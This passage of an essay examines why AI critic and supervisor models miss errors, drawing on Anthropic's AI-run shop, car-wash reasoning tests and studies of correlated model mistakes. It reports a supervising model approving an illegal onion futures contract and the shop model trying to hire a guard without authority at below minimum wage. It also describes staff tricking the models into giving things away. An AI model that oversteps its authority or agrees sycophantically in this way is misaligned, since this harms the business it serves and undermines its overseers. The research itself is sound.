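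A rule like this makes the model look up a particular fact when that fact matters, so it doesn't require a supervisor with good judgement. A standing list of questions could prompt a code reviewer in much the same way.

### Onions, a guard and an election

Cash's worst published decision was to approve a contract on the price of onions. An engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, and whichever side had gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference. At a January price of 80 cents, for example, the shop would owe the customer $60. The contract was a bet on onion prices by a business that sold snacks. The Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, also bans such contracts, but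 neither model saw a problem until another employee told them about the ban. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

Claudius made two other mistakes on its own. When an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius replied that Cash would have had to approve the plan anyway.

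The other blunder came before Cash took up the job, when staff were voting on the new manager's name. One employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It ended up announcing that Mihir himself was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop, and they too found ways to get things for free. Fortune's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reported in June that the project had evolved into stores and cafés run by AI.

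### Rules, office facts and bargaining

Several of these mistakes broke rules the models already had. Selling cubes below cost violated the instruction to make a profit, and a critic that had both the price and the cost could have caught it by comparing them. Offering the guard a wage broke Cash's rule about financial decisions, if that rule was in force by then.

The onion contract and the guard's wage also conflicted with public law, which makes them knowledge errors. The models may well have seen both laws in training, but nobody had asked either model beforehand whether the contract was legal, so it isn't clear whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Cash's apology doesn't show which, because these models were quick to agree with almost anyone.

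Other mistakes depended on facts about the office that any employee could have found out, such as what was in the staff refrigerator, who the customers were, and how people had voted. Claudius couldn't look inside the refrigerator, so missing context may explain why it stocked Coke Zero, but not why it kept selling it after a customer said there were free cans there.

A simpler case of a missing fact comes from Shopify, which provides software for online shops. An engineer who worked on search there found from people's clicks that they preferred plain or black clothing to flashy items. A model that judges search results can identify a sequinned jacket as a jacket, but it can't take into account these shoppers' preference for a plain black one unless somebody who has studied the clicks includes that in its instructions. The engineer cautions that adding a rule for every such discovery can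 make a model worse at judging everything else.

Catching the remaining mistakes required experience with how people bargain. An experienced seller would expect one discount to lead other customers to ask for the same, and would want proof from someone who claims to speak for a whole department. They would also notice that a person who offers $100 for a $15 drink really wants it. People often learn these things by selling and may never write them down.

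Cash's record fits this explanation. Cash cut discounts, which Anthropic had identified as a problem, but then allowed much of the same generosity through refunds. A manager with some experience of customers might have recognised a refund request as another way of asking for a discount. Cash also ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks this is why it had many of the same blind spots.

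### The limits of a single shop

Changes other than Cash's supervision could have contributed to the 80% fall in discounts. While Cash was in charge, Claudius also had newer models, better instructions and better tools, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Project Vend had no comparison shop that ran without a manager.

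The ratio of approvals to refusals is also hard to interpret, because nobody has published a judgement of which requests Cash should have refused. Some refunds must have been fair, for instance when an order never arrived. Suppose Claudius made 900 requests, and Cash refused 100 and approved 800. If only those 100 were unreasonable, Cash made no mistakes, but if 500 were unreasonable, Cash caught at most a fifth of them.

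Many of the customers were AI researchers and engineers who enjoyed trying to trick the model. A shop in an ordinary office might have had far fewer incidents like the onion contract. Anthropic also chose the more entertaining stories to publish.

Although this was only one trial, the onion contract shows that a supervising model can approve a plan it ought to stop. Finding out how often this happens, and whether a human manager would do better, would take an experiment. Anthropic could, for example, switch the manager on in randomly chosen weeks and have people grade every refund and discount without knowing whether the manager was on.

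### Walking to the car wash

Running a shop again takes months, but anyone can ask many models a short question many times. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car, and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

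In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test for the software company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 never were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose walking. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% correctly said to drive.

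Not all later models have improved. In a newer poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models wrongly said to walk. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tested consumer chat services in May, and 21 of 51 runs failed. Four versions of GPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with extended reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly with it on.

A model might say "drive" without having thought about the car, simply because it has learned that driving is the safe answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by writing 100 scenarios in two versions. In one, a hidden requirement rules out the convenient choice. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, can walk. The table gives the share of answers that acted as if the requirement applied,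 for some of the ten models tested:

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect reasoner would score 100% and 0%. The raters' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters had largely agreed, but the best models still come close to those scores. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement in this test, but it sometimes inferred one that wasn't there, which would be a false alarm if it were reviewing work.

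Questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time on average.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,145 harder questions, each built around an impossible plan, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Of the two models from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of these traps and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. The researchers had kept questions that another model got wrong, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

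### Asking the model to look again

A model that has told someone to walk to the car wash will usually correct itself if the next question points to the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected 95% of its answers.

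Missing facts were not the main cause, since the model was right only 30% of the time even when Jo told it in advance that the car was parked in the driveway at home. It was right 85% of the time when it had to write down the situation and the task before recommending anything. In all 17 correct answers, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the other three it had written about getting the person there. After the follow-up question, it corrected only two of those three. Jo attributes this to the structured argument it had already made for walking, though three cases are too few to confirm this.

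This remedy may not work in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same kind of structured instructions. When those instructions were part of a much longer set written for a working product, it was right in at most 30% of trials.

Claudius admitted that its staff discount made little sense but kept offering discounts. Wu and colleagues found similar cases, in which a model noticed the trap but went along with the plan anyway. When they gave these cases to four models again and told them what the trap was, each model rejected more than 90% of the plans, a result similar to that of Jo's corrections.

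All of these follow-up questions gave the answer away, or nearly did. Jo acknowledges this and suggests that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of whether the model can correct itself. Someone who hasn't noticed that the advice is wrong is more likely to ask that than to ask how the car will get there.

Li and colleagues also found that telling a reviewer about a hidden requirement can make it enforce that requirement where it doesn't apply. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their scenarios. When its instructions included the hidden requirement, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, it graded answers correctly wherever the requirement applied. But it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions from which the researchers had removed the requirement. When its instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no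 mistakes on the same set of 480 answers.

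## Why critics miss errors, and how to tell the causes apart

The five kinds of error describe what a reviewer needs in order to see a fault. They leave open why a particular critic missed it. A critic might pass over the missing leap years in the late-fee program because it never thought about leap years, or because it thought about them and got the rule wrong, and those two misses need different remedies. Five causes cover most of the misses described so far, and the late-fee program can illustrate each:

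- The critic lacked a fact. Nobody told it that the library's ledger stores whole cents.
- It had the knowledge and did not apply it. It could explain leap years to anyone who asked, but it read the list of month lengths without thinking of them.
- It shares the author model's mistake. Both models believe that 2100 will be a leap year, say, so the critic approves a repair that gets 2100 wrong.
- The reasoning was too hard. For a book due on 28 February 2028 and returned on 1 March, two errors cancel out, and a critic has to trace both to see why the correct fee is no reassurance.
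- Nobody ever wrote down the knowledge it needed. Only people who have worked at the desk expect borrowers to stay away once the library blocks their cards.

In all five cases, the error is missing from the critic's report, so you can't tell the cause from the report alone. You can find the cause by changing something and checking whether the critic then reports the error.

### True statements that the source does not contain

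A critic with every document it needs can still miss an error because of what it already knows about the subject. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list every claim in a summary that its source text did not support. The best model's F1 score was 0.67. The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors from each model by type. For all four, the most common type was a true claim that was absent from the source.

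In one example, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds that the asteroid was Ryugu. The name is correct, but a reader would wrongly believe that it came from the source. To test whether the model missed such details because they were true, annotators replaced them with similar false ones, such as a different British city. The model caught 88.1% of the false versions, which no longer matched what it had learned.

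A model's misses vary from run to run, so it would probably have caught some of the original errors just by trying again. But chance is unlikely to explain 88%. The critic could find unsupported details, and it seems to have accepted the true ones because it checked them against its own knowledge instead of the source.

A vague warning that a summary contained errors did little to fix this. In tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the warning raised GPT-4o's recall from 51% to 55% but lowered its precision from 77% to 70%. It changed neither figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

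### Different models, the same wrong answers

If a critic shares the author model's mistake, a second model that makes different mistakes should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

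Suppose an author model and a critic get the same 30 questions wrong. At the 60% rate, they give the same wrong answer to 18 of them, and a critic that checks the author's answers against its own will approve all 18. At the random rate, it would approve 10.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which makes it harder to find a critic that is both strong and independent. The questions themselves may explain part of this similarity, though. Accurate models get few questions wrong, and those probably include the most misleading ones and some with errors in the answer key. Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, since people who get a question wrong often pick the same tempting option too.

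Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They took the cases in which at least one model of a pair was wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. For each pair they also estimated how often this would happen by chance, given how often each model errs and how strongly the wrong answers attract other models. The excess is

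(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If chance predicts 10% and the two models actually agree in 22% of cases, the excess is 0.12 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.13.

They then sorted 703 pairs of models by how alike their writing was. They measured this by compressing the models' replies to open-ended prompts, because two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. The average excess in shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar. The remaining excess may partly reflect questions that are hard for every model, because the baseline assumes that the two models err independently. Sorting the pairs by how similar their replies were in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

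Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which could have lowered its score even without shared mistakes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

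Instead of having critics vote, a person can read every objection they raise. One correct critic is then enough, though the person also has to read all the false alarms. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that using several verifiers greatly reduced the errors that got through, but required much more computation because each verifier has to check every answer.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it shares a mistake with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. There were very few shared errors, and parts of the pattern were not statistically significant. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) used a larger sample, of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and found 172 that four models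 all answered incorrectly. If the models' errors were independent and spread evenly over the questions, each model would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce 172 shared errors.

### Judging an answer that the critic could not have given

One of the finance questions in *No Free Labels* concerns a two-year lease of telephones that starts on 1 April 2023. The customer pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The accounting rule for small leases spreads the $21,000 total evenly at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December 2023 is $7,875. Suppose an answer gives $3,000, the amount paid by then. A critic that would have given the same answer has no basis for marking it wrong.

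In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the team added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by six models. Five of those models also marked the same answers as judges, including their own. The researchers could then compare each judge's marking on questions it had answered correctly with its marking on questions it had got wrong.

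The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o had an expert's answer for reference, it judged answers to the questions it had gotten wrong nearly as well as answers to the other questions. So although the questions it got wrong were probably harder in general, which might have made their answers harder to judge, comparing answers wasn't the difficult part. When the reference was its own wrong answer, GPT-4o did worse than with no reference.

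A model can write the reference answers, but someone needs to check them. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed worked almost as well as the experts' own. However, Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the older benchmark were wrong or had invalid reasoning. The judges tested were all models from 2024. Newer models can answer more of the questions, but the same limit could still apply on questions they can't answer.

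A reference answer combines two remedies, because it supplies any fact the critic lacked and also does the reasoning. On hard mathematics, missing facts matter less. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check proofs step by step. All three identified errors more easily in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than in proofs by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step correct, whoever had written it, so the cause seems to be reasoning beyond its ability rather than a shared mistake. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own proofs, where these two causes are hard to separate.

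### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The idea that some knowledge never gets written down is much older than language models. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. If physicists couldn't learn how to build the laser from papers, a model trained on text might miss a good deal of what experienced reviewers know.

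Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages two people send each other. It can imitate small talk. But when one of them faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

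Working experts often hold a similar view. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and used a model to grade the results. Its grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, whose members said that such a system should never decide a case. The paper concludes that judging cases is an act of interpretation. But the models scored only 70 to 74 points on a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, where the committee expected more than 90%. They hadn't mastered the written knowledge, so their failures may be weak evidence that the work also needs unwritten knowledge. Who should be accountable for a decision is also a separate question from who can spot an error in it.

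One good reply to the argument from experience is that much of what people learn in practice is eventually written down, in accident reports, textbooks and forum complaints. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models are trained on a great many accounts of things going wrong. KatanaLarp's models had never been on call for a failing server, yet they described a thundering herd in detail. But what people write down is a biased sample of what they learn. For example, engineers write up system crashes, but librarians seldom record why a borrower stopped coming.

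Models also no longer learn only from other people's text, because developers train them to write programs, run them and learn from whether they work. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone, so it applies less directly to models trained this way. But such training needs a quick, automatic score. Tests provide one for code, whereas a library might need a year to learn that its rule on blocked cards was a mistake.

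People also lose much of their advantage when they see only the text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for flaws in written chains of reasoning, and both found a missing premise harder to detect than a contradiction or an invented claim. An experienced doctor who sees only a patient's note would likewise struggle to notice that it leaves out the patient's cough.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first is unwritten only because it is secret or because nobody has thought to ask about it. The second belongs to the body, like the balance needed to ride a bicycle. People absorb the third by living among others, and he thought it would be the hardest for machines to acquire. If nurses explain why they watch elderly patients drink, their hospital can add the explanation to a critic's instructions. It is less clear what a shop could write down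 to teach a model to recognise when a customer is taking advantage of it. An experiment could measure how many real misses come from unwritten knowledge, which these arguments can't establish.

### Testing a hundred misses

Suppose a company has collected 100 errors that its critic missed. Each one should be an error that the critic missed on several identical runs, since a single run misses some by luck. The company also needs a repaired version of each piece of work, to measure false alarms. It can then change the review one step at a time, keeping the earlier changes in place for as long as errors remain:

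1. Supply the local facts without hinting at what might go wrong. For the retry function in KatanaLarp's test, this could be a note that 1,000 clients use it.
2. Ask a pointed question that adds no new facts, such as what happens when all the clients fail at once.
3. Give the same material and question to an unrelated model of similar ability.
4. Allow more computation, and then tools for running code and searching.
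5. Give everything to experienced people.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Further errors found | Apparent cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts | 36 | Missing fact |
| Pointed question | 17 | Knowledge not applied |
| Unrelated model | 9 | Shared mistake |
| More computation and tools | 13 | Reasoning too hard |
| Experienced people | 8 | Unwritten knowledge |
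| Found by nobody | 17 | Unclear |

How important each cause looks can depend on which help the critic gets first. When the company supplied the facts first, missing facts seemed to cause twice as many misses as unused knowledge. If it had asked the pointed question first, the critic might have found 25 errors from the question alone and another 28 once it also had the facts. The total would still be 53, but the two causes would look about equally important.

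The difference arises because either remedy can fix some errors, while others need both. In this example, either the facts or the question would have been enough to fix 14 errors, so those errors have no single cause, and whichever remedy is tried first gets the credit. Another 6 errors need both, so whichever remedy is tried second gets the credit. To find this out, the company would have to try the facts alone, the question alone and both together, and record the result for every error.

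False alarms can change the interpretation even more. When the company asked the pointed question, 64 errors were still unresolved, and the critic reported 17 of them. If it also reports the same fault in 12 of the 64 repaired versions, it would report about 12 of the faulty versions without having noticed the error, so only about 5 of its 17 finds are evidence that the question helped it apply its knowledge. If it raises only one false alarm, nearly all 17 count. KatanaLarp's pointed questions raised detection from 13% to 100%, but without this control on sound work.

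An unrelated model may find nine more errors just because it is better at the task. To check for this, a reviewer can also try an equally able model from the same family as the one that wrote the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes a similar comparison, separating checks by the same model, by related models and by models from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a more thorough design for questions about medical images. Every model judges every model's wrong answers without being told which model wrote them. The analysis then adjusts for how readily each judge accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are, and tests whether a model is still more likely to accept its own. Even if it is, the reason could be that the style is familiar. If the unrelated model finds no errors, it may share the original model's mistake, as models from different companies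 often do.

Tools make it harder to tell whether a model missed an error because the reasoning was hard or because it lacked facts, since it can use tools to gather facts. Claude Opus 5 did this when it downloaded archived web pages to test a change to yt-dlp. If a model finds 5 of the 13 errors in the fourth step with longer reasoning and the other 8 only with tools, it may have missed many of those 8 because it lacked facts.

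The eight errors that only people found may have required unwritten knowledge. The company could ask the reviewers what made them suspicious, add their explanations to the critic's instructions, and test the critic on new errors of the same type. If the critic then finds those errors, the knowledge was unwritten but could be written down. If reviewers reliably find such errors but their explanations don't help the critic, that would be the best evidence that the knowledge can't be put into words.

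Nobody found 17 of the errors, so those show no advantage for people over the critic. The evidence may have been missing from the material, as with the patient's cough. The other 83 don't show how the critic compares with people overall, because the company chose errors that the critic had missed, so its score had to be zero. A fair comparison would require people to review all the original work, including the errors that the critic caught.

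### When experienced people disagree

The last step depends on experienced people agreeing about what the errors are, and often they don't. OpenAI's *GDPval*, published in 2025, had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work from their own fields without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The professionals agreed with one another about 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automatic grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time.

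A second professional would have disagreed with the first nearly as often as the grader did, so the 66% figure doesn't show that the grader was wrong a third of the time. Similarly, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

The 71% is not quite a ceiling, though. Suppose one piece of work is always truly better, there are no ties, and each professional picks the better piece with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two professionals agree when both are right or both are wrong:

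*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, which gives *p* ≈ 0.82.

If professionals disagree because they sometimes misjudge which piece is better, a perfect grader would agree with a professional 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees 66% of the time would pick the better piece in about 75% of cases. This calculation doesn't apply if the professionals disagree because they want different things from the work, since then no single piece is better. We can't tell from the agreement figures alone which explanation is right.

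Detailed marking rules leave less room for disagreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marked answers to Brazilian university entrance questions using specific criteria. Their agreement with each other was 0.82 on the scale where 0 is chance, while a model judge's agreement with them was 0.69 and 0.64. The model usually marked more leniently. Because the people largely agreed on the right answer, this gap is easier to attribute to a weakness in the model than the five-point gap in *GDPval*. Before testing its 100 misses, a company should have several experts confirm each error and set aside those on which they disagree.

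### Sorting errors by unusual wording

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, draw the line between detectable and undetectable errors in a different place, by whether an error leaves unusual wording behind. Their program ranks each word by how common it is in Wikipedia and by how common it is in the passage, then calculates

log₂(rank in Wikipedia ÷ rank in the passage).

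"Phosphorylation" is about the 45,000th most common word in Wikipedia. If it is the third most common word in a short paragraph, its score is log₂(15,000), or about 14. An ordinary word used at its usual rate scores about zero. The program runs in a fraction of a millisecond and doesn't analyze the passage's meaning.

Each of the scheme's three tiers has an expected detection score, which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound passage. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

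| Tier | Typical errors | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented names and quantities, rare words that don't belong | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| 1.5 | Wrong relations or circumstances | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 2 | Wrong facts or reasoning in ordinary vocabulary | 0.50 |

In tests on summaries, the program scored 0.646 for names that did not appear in the source article, but it could not reliably detect pronouns that referred to the wrong person. On a set of common misconceptions, it scored 0.940 for errors about time and only 0.42 to 0.45 for categories such as science and politics. These results broadly fit the scheme, but Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin derived the tiers from results on these same benchmarks, so a fair test would need new benchmarks.

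The tiers are based on the limits of counting words, but a language-model critic has different limits, so Tier 2 includes some of the easiest errors for a critic and some of the hardest. The extra day in the late-fee program is in Tier 2 because "+ 1" is very common in code, but a critic can find the error by reading the comment above it. The rule on blocked cards is also in Tier 2, and a critic might need years of experience at the desk to question it.

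The name Ryugu is the opposite case. It is a rare word that doesn't appear in the source, which makes it a Tier 1 error, and critics overlooked such details because they were true. A word count doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so it could catch some errors that a knowledgeable critic misses, but it would also raise many false alarms. Rarity alone scored only 0.622 when the researchers tried it on the names of people, organisations and places. Searching the source for the name would be a simpler and more reliable way to catch this particular error.
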